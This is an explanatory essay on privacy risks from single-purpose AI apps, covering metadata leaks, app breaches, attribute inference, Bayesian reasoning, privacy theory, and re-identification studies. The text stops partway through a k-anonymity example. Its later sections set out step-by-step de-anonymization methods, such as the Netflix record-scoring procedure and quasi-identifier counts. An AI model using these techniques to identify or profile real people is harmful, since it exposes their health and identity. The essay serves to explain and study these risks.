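# Sensitive inferences from harmless-looking inputs to single-purpose AI tools

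## Narrow AI tools and what users send them

A narrow AI tool is a product that offers its user one function, whatever model runs behind it. Examples include plant identifiers, calorie counters, transcribers, photo editors and grammar checkers. People send these tools photos of leaves or lunches, meeting recordings and draft letters, most of which look harmless. Such material can still support a sensitive inference, a conclusion about a person's identity, location, health or other private matter that the person did not state. A meeting recording contains voices as well as words, and a photo of lunch may show a hospital canteen in the background. The privacy questions are how often such inferences are correct and whether a tool with one function exposes its user to fewer of them than a general chatbot would.

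The definition depends on what the tool offers the user and leaves almost everything else open. One plant identifier may run on a model that can only produce plant names, and another on a model that can also read handwriting and describe a room. The input may be a cropped leaf or a full photograph with its date and coordinates. The tool's owner may delete the picture within the hour or keep it for years and find new uses for it. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) contrasts older machine-learning models, which often worked in one domain and had foreseeable uses, with large language models (the systems behind chatbots), which take in many kinds of data and make inferences across domains. The contrast is fair for models but does not apply to products, because a narrow product may contain either kind of model.

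### Where the model runs

Plant identifiers show three arrangements that look much alike on the screen.

Seek, a free app from the nonprofit iNaturalist, identifies species with a small model that runs on the phone. Version 2.0, released in 2019, covered 15,798 species and 12,524 broader groups such as genera and families. It identified what was in the camera's view before the user took a picture, and a developer later confirmed that this worked offline on newer devices. Small models like this are common. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files in 54 groups on one virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, including some for filtering text messages and managing power.

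An app that runs its model on the phone may still send data elsewhere. According to iNaturalist's *Seek Privacy Policy* (2023), Seek transmits coordinates to find species near the user, after rounding them to two decimal places, which leaves a grid of roughly a kilometre. Image files that the app submits for automatic identification may contain an exact location. iNaturalist generally deletes these images within an hour, but its server logs can hold IP addresses (the numbers that identify a device's internet connection) and the rounded coordinates for up to 60 days.

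Pl@ntNet, a project of four French research organisations, processes queries on its own servers. The user sends a photograph, and the system compares it with a reference collection and returns a list of likely species. According to CIRAD's *Pl@ntNet* (2021), the collection then held about 2.9 million images and covered some 29,000 species. A query consists of the photographs, the date and time, and, if the user has enabled them, the coordinates and place name. Pl@ntNet stores all this with the type of device and, for anyone logged in, the account number. The project wants the data for scientific research, to map wild species, follow flowering dates and spot invasive plants. It also uses queries, including stray photographs of other things, to train its engine to reject pictures that do not show a plant. Many users welcome the research, but it is a second use of photographs sent in to identify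 a plant.

The remaining arrangement is the wrapper, a narrow tool that passes its users' inputs to another company's general-purpose model. One example is Plant ID, an app sold by Xionprotech, a small company in Pennsylvania. According to Xionprotech's *Plant ID — Privacy Policy* (2026), the app sends each image with a prompt to Google's Gemini, and Google's terms govern what happens to the image there. Xionprotech does not ask for a name, and it keeps the user's plant library on the phone. Gemini is not specialized for plants, and it analyzes a leaf because the prompt asks about one.

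Real products mix these arrangements. BeMyForager, a foraging app, sends a plant photo to a back end that its developer rents, which forwards the photo to three outside services, including Pl@ntNet. The developer promises that the back end does not keep the photo after processing, but cannot make that promise for the outside services.

Users can seldom find out which arrangement applies. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching. Fourteen had privacy policies that mentioned processing by an outside AI company, and only five of those named the company. Monitoring an app's network traffic helps only partly, because an outsider cannot see where a request goes after it reaches the app's own server. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) point out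 that Google and Apple both require developers to declare how they handle data but cannot check what happens on a developer's servers.

### A houseplant on a windowsill

For example, someone whose houseplant has yellowing leaves might photograph it on the windowsill and send the picture to a plant identifier.

A plant identification tool needs only a tight crop of the leaf, showing its outline, its veins and perhaps the pattern of any yellowing. A rough location also helps with a wild plant because it narrows the list of candidate species, but it hardly helps with a potted plant from a shop.

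The photo of the plant also shows a street with a church tower through the window, a medicine box with a legible brand name beside the pot, and the photographer's faint reflection in the glass. None of this helps to name the plant, and the user, who was looking at the leaves, may not have noticed it.

A photo file also carries metadata that isn't visible on the screen. Phones record the date and time, the phone's make and model, and often the coordinates in each photo, using a standard format called EXIF. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari, 2025) describes a test of 5,000 popular Android apps that ask for access to both stored files and the internet. Testers shared images through the apps, and the researchers inspected the outgoing traffic. They found sensitive metadata in the traffic from 1,095 apps, about 22 percent. The phone model was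 sent by 1,055 apps, the date and time by 1,043, and the GPS position by 680. Some apps have good reason to send metadata, such as a backup service that preserves a picture's date, but nearly four-fifths of the apps sent none of it, which suggests that most functions don't need it. On iPhones, Apple's *Photos & Privacy* tells users that an app with access to a photo also receives associated metadata such as location, though users can leave out the location when they send a picture through the system's sharing menu.

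The vendor receives account data regardless of what the picture shows. Google warns users that they cannot hide their IP address from any app or website, and that the address usually reveals something about their location. A subscription adds a payment record. Earlier requests also accumulate. A year of pictures from the same windowsill, with a two-week gap in August, amounts to a record of someone's home and holidays. Cropping the photograph and stripping its metadata would not change these records.

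Radway and colleagues conclude more generally that a phone app with permission to read a photograph receives the file itself, and can therefore draw any inference the photograph makes possible.

### Who may learn something from the request

Six kinds of recipient could learn something about the user from the houseplant picture or from the data around it.

- The vendor receives the request in any arrangement that uses a server, and may keep it, as Pl@ntNet does.
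- The model provider receives the image and the prompt if the tool is a wrapper. The user may never have heard of this company or agreed to anything with it.
- Advertising and analytics companies receive data through code that the vendor has built into the app. The privacy label on the App Store's *PlantSnap* page lists location, identifiers and usage data as information that may serve to track the user across other companies' apps and websites. On the App Store's *PlantIn* page, for a rival plant identifier, the tracking list has identifiers and usage data.
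- A later buyer may acquire the records, either from a data broker or by taking over the company. MyFitnessPal bought the calorie counter Cal AI, which estimates the contents of a meal from a photo, as The Next Web reported in *MyFitnessPal acquires Cal AI, the viral calorie-tracking app built by teens*.
- A thief may copy whatever the vendor has stored. SC Media, in *Over 3M allegedly impacted by Cal AI app breach*, described a leaked collection with names, dates of birth, heights, weights and diet goals. Cal AI had not confirmed the breach at that point, though researchers who looked at the files thought them genuine.
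- Whoever receives the output may learn from that alone. When a Pl@ntNet user chooses to contribute an observation, the photograph becomes public with its date, the username and, if enabled, the place. An iNaturalist staff member, explaining why children under 13 could not use that organisation's main app, called each observation there "a public record of where and when the observer happened to be".

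These recipients do not all receive the same data. Advertising code may receive an identifier and a list of taps but not the picture. Georgiou and colleagues found at least one tracker in every app they examined, but they recorded only which companies the apps contacted, not what each company received. Several of the most common trackers, such as Crashlytics, are designed to report software crashes. Even a company that receives the picture learns nothing from the medicine box in it until somebody looks at the picture or runs a model on it.

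Stealing user data can take little skill. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes a leak from Chat & Ask AI, a general chat app that Malwarebytes also calls a "wrapper" because it runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent researcher reported reaching 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the leak was caused by a misconfiguration of Google Firebase, a service where many small developers store data. A misconfigured Firebase store reportedly exposed the Cal AI files too. In the Chat & Ask AI case, the weak point was the small company between users and the large model providers, so the providers' own security did not protect the messages.

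### Four ways for private facts to come out

Privacy research separates several routes that everyday talk of a "leak" runs together. All four could start from the windowsill.

- Direct disclosure: the input itself states the fact, as when a pharmacy label on the medicine box shows the user's name.
- Attribute inference: someone predicts a fact about a person from other data, for example an illness from the brand of medicine.
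- Re-identification: someone links a record or account that carries no name to a particular person, perhaps by matching the church tower and the angle of view to one flat.
- Extraction of memorized training data: someone gets a model to reproduce material from its training set, which could include the photograph if the vendor had trained on it.

Extraction and attribute inference are easy to confuse because in both cases a model produces something private. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) defines extraction as the recovery of memorized training content and attribute inference as an attack on sensitive properties that nobody has explicitly disclosed. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), extraction exploits what a model stored during training, while attribute inference mostly happens when the model is in use and reasons from context. If a vendor keeps a promise never to train on users'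 pictures, that rules out extraction of those pictures but does not prevent inference from them. *Position* (2025), which reviews 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, finds that memorization receives outsized attention while more pressing harms, including inference, get too little.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Studies of inference report their results in several measures, and a figure that sounds impressive in one can look poor in another.

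Precision is the share of a model's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of all targets that the model finds. Suppose 100 people use a plant identifier and 10 of them take a certain medicine. A model that looks at their pictures flags 8 people, and 6 of them do take it. Its precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and its recall is 6/10, or 60 percent. If the model instead flags 20 people, 9 of them correctly, recall rises to 90 percent and precision drops to 45 percent. Either number alone can mislead. For example, a model that flags everybody has perfect recall but only 10 percent precision.

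In a small study, Georgiou and colleagues had two language models read 24 privacy policies and compared the answers with their own reading. Both models identified every policy that disclosed audio recording, for a recall of 1.00. Their precision was 0.92 because they also counted one app whose statement about audio was in its terms of use rather than its privacy policy. In checking whether policies named their trackers, both models had a precision of 1.00, but their recall was 0.93 because they missed a tracker that one app named only in a table of cookie settings.

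Top-1 and top-3 accuracy apply when a model returns a ranked list, as plant identifiers do. If the correct species comes first for 6 out of 10 photographs and second or third for another 2, top-1 accuracy is 60 percent and top-3 accuracy is 80 percent. The same measures apply to guesses about people, such as the city where a photograph was taken. Top-3 accuracy is never lower than top-1 accuracy, so it can overstate how useful a model is to someone who needs a single answer. It may be more relevant for someone who can check three cities against other evidence.

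AUC, short for "area under the curve", applies when a model gives each person a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Suppose two people with an illness have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three people without it have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The ill person has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1. AUC measures only the ordering, so unlike precision, it does not depend on how common the illness is. When an illness is rare, a model with an AUC of 0.83 can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

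## When a guess about a person is a sensitive inference

A medicine box in the background of a houseplant photo makes it more likely that the photographer is ill, though it doesn't prove it. An inference in this sense is a change in probability, from a prior (how likely the fact was before the evidence) to a posterior (how likely it is given the evidence). The size of the change can be calculated, but people disagree about whether making the inference wrongs the person.

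### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it at all. When we know nothing else about a person, the natural prior is the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the population.

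Suppose that 1 percent of a plant identifier's users have a certain illness, and that somebody runs a model over the users' photos to look for signs of it. The model has a sensitivity (recall) of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so it flags 80 percent of the ill users and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones. Among 10,000 users, it flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 80 of the 1,070 flags are right, so a flagged user has about a 7.5 percent chance of being ill.

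That is 7.5 times the prior, yet more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Which fact matters more depends on how the recipient uses the flags. An advertiser selling a treatment gains a lot from reaching a group with 7.5 times the usual share of patients and loses little by showing the ad to the rest. An employer who turned away every flagged applicant would reject about 12 healthy people for each ill one.

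Repeated flags quickly raise the probability of illness. The prior odds are 1 to 99. A flag is eight times as likely for an ill user as for a healthy one (80 percent against 10 percent), so each flag multiplies the odds by eight. After one flag the odds are 8 to 99, which is the 7.5 percent probability found above. A second flag raises the probability to 39 percent and a third to 84 percent. An unflagged photo lowers it, so if the model flags two photos but not a third, the probability is about 13 percent.

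The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that a healthy person who sets off one false alarm is no more likely than other healthy people to set off the next. Three photos of the same medicine box are not independent. If the box belongs to the user's partner, all three lead the model to the same error, and the second and third add almost nothing. A photo, a shopping record and a voice recording come closer to independence, which is one reason a company that can combine sources learns more than one that holds a long series from a single source.

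### The Facebook Likes study

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known early demonstration that harmless-looking data supports such inferences. It used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States, who averaged about 170 Likes each. The volunteers had also supplied their profiles, and some had taken psychological tests or answered surveys. Kosinski and colleagues compressed the table of users and Likes into at most 100 numerical components per user, fitted standard regression models to predict each attribute, and tested the models on users left out of the fitting.

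| Distinction predicted from Likes | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents together or separated before the user turned 21 | 0.60 |

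Few of these predictions relied on Likes that directly revealed the attribute. Fewer than 5 percent of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weak hints from popular pages such as "Britney Spears". Some hints had no visible connection to the attribute, such as liking "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Even one random Like gave better than chance accuracy, and each further Like helped less.

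The study's method is now dated. It relied on Likes, which were then public by default, and on thousands of people who had already disclosed the attribute in question. A language model can guess at a user's job or health from a single request, using what it has learned about the world in general. The 2013 figures still circulate, however, and are easy to misread. According to the abstract, the study's model "correctly discriminates" between gay and heterosexual men in 88 percent of cases. That figure is the AUC, so each case is a pair of men, one from each group. People don't come in such pairs outside a study, and the figure doesn't show how often a guess about one person would be right.

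When a trait is rare, a classifier with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The researchers labelled 4.3 percent of the men gay, based on a profile field about whom they were interested in. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off with a sensitivity and a specificity of about 80 percent each. Among 1,000 men, that cut-off would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the others, so only 15 percent of the flagged men would be gay. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags only 1 percent of the heterosexual men would find 11 of the 43 gay men and still flag 10 others.

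Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reject the conclusion some scholars have drawn from results like these, that AI can infer "everything from everything" and special protection for sensitive kinds of data is therefore pointless. They argue that the developers of many such models fit a complicated attribute to whatever data is available, then treat a high score as proof that the model has found the attribute. One well-cited study used a questionnaire to label paid online workers "depressed" or "healthy", then predicted the label from the colors in their Instagram pictures. A clinician would use such a questionnaire as only one part of a diagnosis, so the model learned to predict a questionnaire result rather than an illness. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also point to chains of inference, such as from a phone's motion sensor to a way of walking and then to an emotion,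 in which an error at one step can cause errors at the next.

*A megastudy on the predictability of personal information from facial images* tested whether 349 attributes could be predicted from photos of 969 people. Only 23 percent could be predicted better than chance. One of the more successful predictions was whether the person used an iPhone's browser (AUC 0.84), probably because the phone's camera had left traces in the image. The sample was small, and a larger one might reveal weaker links, but the result still supports judging each inference by its own evidence.

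### Whether an inference can breach privacy

Even if an inference is well founded, it may be unclear whether it breaches anyone's privacy, and two schools of thought give different answers.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, offers one answer. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a published result. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums rise whether or not her data was in the study. Researchers have built an argument on this example that can be set out in steps.

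1. A study of many people can establish a general pattern, such as the link between smoking and cancer.
2. The pattern would come out much the same without any one participant's record.
3. Anyone who knows the pattern, and knows that Mary smokes, can infer her raised risk without her record.
4. An inference breaches a person's data only if the inclusion of that data caused it.
5. Inferring Mary's risk therefore breaches no data of hers.

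The argument depends mostly on the premise about causation, which *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) defends explicitly. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven colleagues applied the argument to the US census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). Critics had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from names and addresses, and took it as a sign of weak protection that census data with differential privacy worked as well for this as data without it. The researchers replied that the critics had learned a pattern linking surnames, neighborhoods and ethnicity, but not anyone's census answers, and that to call this a violation would be to "define science to be a privacy attack".

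The other answer is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) applies it to inference.

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, which is not the same as secrecy.
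2. Norms that belong to a social context, such as healthcare or education, determine which flows are appropriate. A complete norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality.
3. An inference can produce information of a different type from the input, as when a shop works out from purchases that a customer is pregnant.
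4. A norm that allowed the input to flow does not automatically allow the inferred fact to flow.
5. An inference can therefore violate privacy even though the person shared every input willingly.

Nissenbaum gives the example of a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's records and predicts users' heart conditions from their weight and step counts. Companies often say they may draw any conclusion they like from data they lawfully hold, which Nissenbaum compares to defending a fertilizer bomb by saying that each ingredient is harmless. She thinks each new flow of information needs its own assessment, by its effects on the people concerned, on wider social values and on the purposes of the context. The norms for pregnancy therefore do not automatically apply to vitamin sales, even if those sales could reveal a pregnancy.

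Such an assessment is slow, and Nissenbaum concedes that there may be no established norm for comparison, because new kinds of data and new intermediaries appear so fast. For example, few people have a settled expectation of what may be inferred about them on a foraging app's server.

The two schools partly address different questions. *PIMENTO* (2026) calls contextual integrity normative, because it determines whether information ought to flow, and differential privacy descriptive, because it limits what can be learned from the flow. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) combines the two. Dwork starts by assuming that every problem of controlling access, flow and purpose has been solved, and asks what risk remains in publishing statistics.

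Those problems are not solved in consumer apps, which limits how far Mary's case applies to them. The inference from the houseplant photo depends on both the photo itself and the data from which a model learned that a certain brand of medicine treats a certain illness. Dwork's argument shows that the user has no grounds to complain about the discovery of that pattern, but nobody could have applied it to this user without the photo. By the same causal test, the user's data did cause the inference. This point doesn't arise in Mary's example, which assumes that the insurer knows she smokes.

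There is still disagreement about facts that the recipient already holds. Bun and colleagues argue that a prediction of someone's ethnicity is not about that person, because it changes if she moves house. That is true of the pattern behind the prediction, but a lender who used the prediction to refuse her a loan would be making a decision about her. Contextual integrity describes that situation better than their argument does.

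### Three hard cases

Suppose a vendor's model correctly infers from a medicine box that a user has epilepsy, and the result sits in a log that nobody reads. The user has suffered no harm, so on Dwork's account there is little to object to. For Nissenbaum, the inference may still be objectionable. She argues that if the norm is that a company learns of someone's sexual orientation only when that person posts it, a company that works it out by other means still violates the norm. The same reasoning applies to epilepsy. This seems right when the vendor has a usable record, since a thief or a later buyer could read the log. It is less convincing when the model could have drawn the conclusion but did not, because then no information about epilepsy has reached anyone.

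Suppose an insurer buys the flag and raises the premium of a user who is healthy, as more than nine in ten flagged users would be in the worked example above. The user is plainly harmed, but the harm is hard to explain as a loss of privacy if privacy means keeping secrets, because no true secret has come out. Under contextual integrity, this is still a privacy violation, because a claim about the user's health, true or not, has reached an insurer on terms the user never accepted. Kosinski and colleagues warned that incorrect predictions could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or even life, and gave the example of a retailer whose vouchers wrongly suggest to a family that an unmarried woman is pregnant. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what AI might infer from their videos, and harm from inaccurate inferences was one of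 the four main risks that emerged. A wrong guess can also lead people to give up more privacy, because the obvious way to correct it is to hand over real medical records.

Relatives make the causal test harder to apply. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, imagine Ada and her son Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's answer on the published result. But Ada's genes influence both her answer and Byron's, so her actual condition can affect the result by up to twice the limit for a single answer. Tschantz and colleagues use a distinction from the computer scientist Frank McSherry to explain that differential privacy protects secrets *from* you, meaning the data you hand over, but not every secret *about* you.

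Even if Ada stays out of the survey, Byron's disclosure of his own diagnosis can support a very strong inference about her. For a rare disease that a child normally inherits from one affected parent, his diagnosis raises the probability that Ada carries the gene from almost zero to about one half. A test that covers only misuse of Ada's data would not flag this inference, because she supplied no data. Contextual integrity treats her as the subject and Byron as the sender, so it can distinguish a doctor who takes a family history from an insurer who extracts the same remark from a transcript. Here it is clearly the more useful of the two, though it doesn't measure how much Ada has lost.

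### What users find acceptable

If norms decide which inferences are acceptable, it helps to know what people expect. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant exported their own chat history, and a program extracted facts from it and drew further conclusions about the person. Participants then each rated up to 12 of these conclusions on five-point scales, giving 215 ratings in total. They picked six that stood out, and the program added those it had scored as most sensitive among the rest.

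Most participants were more curious than upset. Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and participants considered 77 percent of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. The 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman did not dispute the program's conclusion that she might be socially isolated, but she was taken aback that it could infer this from her chats.

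Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. Of the 166 they considered accurate, they judged 23 not useful for the system to know. They were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones. In one of those 22, the program had mistaken a detail in a pasted job advertisement for a fact about the applicant.

The recipient of an inference mattered most to participants' comfort. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants said they had chosen to deal with the platform but had not agreed to deal with the others. They were less comfortable with inferences about relationships than with inferences about interests, even when only the platform would use them (3.11 against 4.17).

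These ratings fit contextual integrity better than any rule based on the content of an inference alone. But the survey always paired the recipient with the purpose, so their effects cannot be separated. The sample was small, and the participants were young and comfortable with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' program and may differ from what ChatGPT infers.

Twelve of the study's 18 participants objected to inferences that fell outside their main use of ChatGPT, such as conclusions about family life drawn from an account kept for work. The study did not cover single-purpose tools, but a plant identifier has a much narrower purpose than a chatbot, so by the same reasoning almost any conclusion about its user would fall outside that purpose.

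## Identifying people from records without names

An inference about someone's health or family life matters more when the recipient knows who the person is, so organizations often remove names, addresses and phone numbers before sharing records. The remaining details can still point to one person. Most research on this problem has used hospital records, film ratings and phone data rather than the logs of single-purpose tools, but the details in a running diary can identify someone in the same way.

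### Quasi-identifiers and bits

A quasi-identifier is a detail that doesn't identify anyone by itself but can when combined with others. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Latanya Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of Hampshire, an Illinois town with its own ZIP code (the US postal code). Many people in Illinois are Black, and about half are women, but reportedly only two Black women lived in Hampshire. A nameless hospital record with that ZIP code, race and sex would narrow the patient to two people, and a birth date would almost certainly identify which one.

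Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. A fact true of a share p of the population supplies log₂(1/p) bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to identify any one of the world's eight billion people.

Sex supplies about 1 bit. If lives last 78 years, there are 78 × 365 = 28,470 possible birth dates, so a birth date supplies up to 14.8 bits. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a total of 29.7 bits for ZIP code, sex and birth date, which leaves about 14 for the ZIP code. Identifying one American takes between 28 and 29 bits, so in theory these three facts are enough. They are also enough to identify one person worldwide, because a ZIP code shows that the person lives in the United States, which supplies about 4.5 more bits.

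Adding up bits in this way assumes that the facts are independent. If they are correlated, the second fact supplies less than it would alone:

H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A) ≤ H(A) + H(B)

Here H(A) is the average number of bits in fact A, and H(B | A) is the average number that B adds for someone who already knows A. One ZIP code in Sweeney's data covers a university campus, where 4,666 of the 5,418 residents were aged 19 to 24. Learning that an American was in that age group supplies about 3.5 bits, because only 9 percent were. For a resident of the campus, it supplies only 0.2 bits. A 70-year-old there would stand out much more than usual, but correlation between facts always lowers the average total.

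### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Hospital data that many US states collected and passed on had no names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex. According to *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's lab, these three details were enough to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

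To estimate how many Americans were exposed in this way, Sweeney used 1990 census counts of residents in each age group in each ZIP code. Sweeney compared each count with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date for that age group. If there were no more people than combinations, Sweeney counted the whole group as likely to be unique. By this method, 87 percent of the population was likely to be unique based on ZIP code, sex and birth date. The figure was 53 percent with town instead of ZIP code, and 18 percent with county.

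Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000. Golle started from the number of men and women of each age in each ZIP code and assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If n people share a sex, a birth year and a ZIP code, the expected number with a birthday to themselves is

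n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

For 100 people, that is about 76.

Golle could not explain the gap between the two estimates, but suspected that it came from how the 1990 census tabulated ages by ZIP code. Sweeney's counting rule looks like another cause. There are 4,380 combinations of sex and birth date for people aged 19 to 24, so under the rule, everyone in a group of 4,380 such people would count as likely to be unique. If their birthdays fell at random, only about 37 percent of them would have a combination that no one else in the group shared. The lower estimate is therefore the better one to quote, though it still covers most of the population.

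Golle also showed how quickly anonymity returns when a record contains less detail.

| Birth information, with sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Half of Americans under 50 shared their sex, birth year and ZIP code with roughly 200 people or more. Even when a full birth date doesn't identify someone uniquely, it leaves few other people who match. With only the county and full birth date, 44 percent of the population were in a group of five or fewer.

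### Film ratings

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films and published about 100 million ratings for contestants to use. The ratings came from 480,189 subscribers, around one in eight of its customers. Each record listed the film, the rating and the date, but not the subscriber's name. Netflix told subscribers that they probably could not reliably find even their own records.

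In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record. Their method scores every record against a few films the person is believed to have rated.

1. For each of these films, compare the believed rating and date with those in the record. The film earns e^(−rating difference/1.5) + e^(−days apart/30) points. A perfect match earns 2 points, and one that is a star and a month out earns 0.88.
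2. Multiply the points by 1/log(number of subscribers who rated the film). A film with 100 raters then counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Add up the weighted points to get the record's score.
4. Subtract the second-best score from the best, and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is below 1.5, report that there is no match.

The last step matters most for judging the evidence because it stops the method from always naming somebody. When the researchers deleted the person's record and reran the search, the method usually found no match.

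Eight films, with two of them wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks, were enough to single out 99 percent of records. Two films were enough for 68 percent if the dates were accurate to within three days. For the other 32 percent, two films cut the missing information from 19 bits to about 3, or from half a million candidates to the equivalent of eight. Without any dates, knowing six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular was enough to single out 84 percent.

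In these tests, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the outsider's knowledge from the Netflix records and added errors to it. They also tried real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb. For two of these users, the best-matching Netflix record scored far higher than the runner-up, by 28 standard deviations in one case and 15 in the other. For nearly all the others, the lead was at most 2 standard deviations. One of the two matched records contained ratings that suggested the user's politics and religion, which the user's IMDb ratings did not. Nobody confirmed either match, and the researchers presented this part only as a proof of concept.

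### Places and times

Location records can also single people out, because few people are in the same places at the same hours. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records that gave the hourly positions of 1.5 million people, to the nearest phone antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

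Blurring the data reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would cut uniqueness by about a fifth, and making the data a thousand times coarser would cut it by about half.

The figure depends on how much people use their phones. In the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone* found that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of frequent callers, and that further points raised this only to about 80 percent. Frequent callers were 37 percent of users there, and the others left far fewer records. De Montjoye's group used simulated traces to test whether larger datasets protect people better, and its paper's title states the conclusion: *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*.

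### Estimating uniqueness from a sample

Published datasets seldom cover everyone, so a record that looks unique may have a double among the people left out. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, set out to calculate how likely that is. If a combination of attributes has probability p, and the population contains n people, the chance that nobody else shares one person's combination is

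(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The hard part is estimating p for a combination that appears only once in the sample. Their model learns how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes, such as age and marital status, is associated. It uses these to estimate the probability of a whole combination, even one that does not appear in the sample.

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data, where they could count how many people actually had matching records. Even when trained on only 1 percent of a population, the model was usually right about who was unique. Among records that it rated more than 95 percent likely to be unique, an average of 6.7 percent were not.

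They then estimated that Weld had a 58 percent chance of being the only person in Massachusetts with his ZIP code, birth date and sex. The chance that Sweeney had the right record was higher, 77 percent, because a guess between two people who share those details is still right half the time. If the hospital data had also listed that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8 percent.

The study is best known for its estimate that 99.98 percent of people would have a unique combination of 15 demographic attributes. The abstract gives this figure for Americans in general, although the calculation covered Massachusetts. The figure also measures uniqueness, not how often an attack would succeed, so it applies only to an attacker who already has correct information on all 15 attributes.

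### k-anonymity

One response is to remove detail from the records until nobody stands out. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers appears in at least k records. The six records below come from a sample table in Sweeney's paper, with each birth date cut to the year and the race column removed. They are 2-anonymous because every combination of birth year, sex and ZIP code appears twice.

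| Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Medical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | M | 02141 | Short of breath |
| 1965 | M | 02141 | Chest pain |
| 1965 | F | 02138 | Hypertension |
| 1965 | F | 02138 | Hypertension |
| 1967 | M | 02138 | Chest pain |
| 1967 | M | 02138 | Chest pain |

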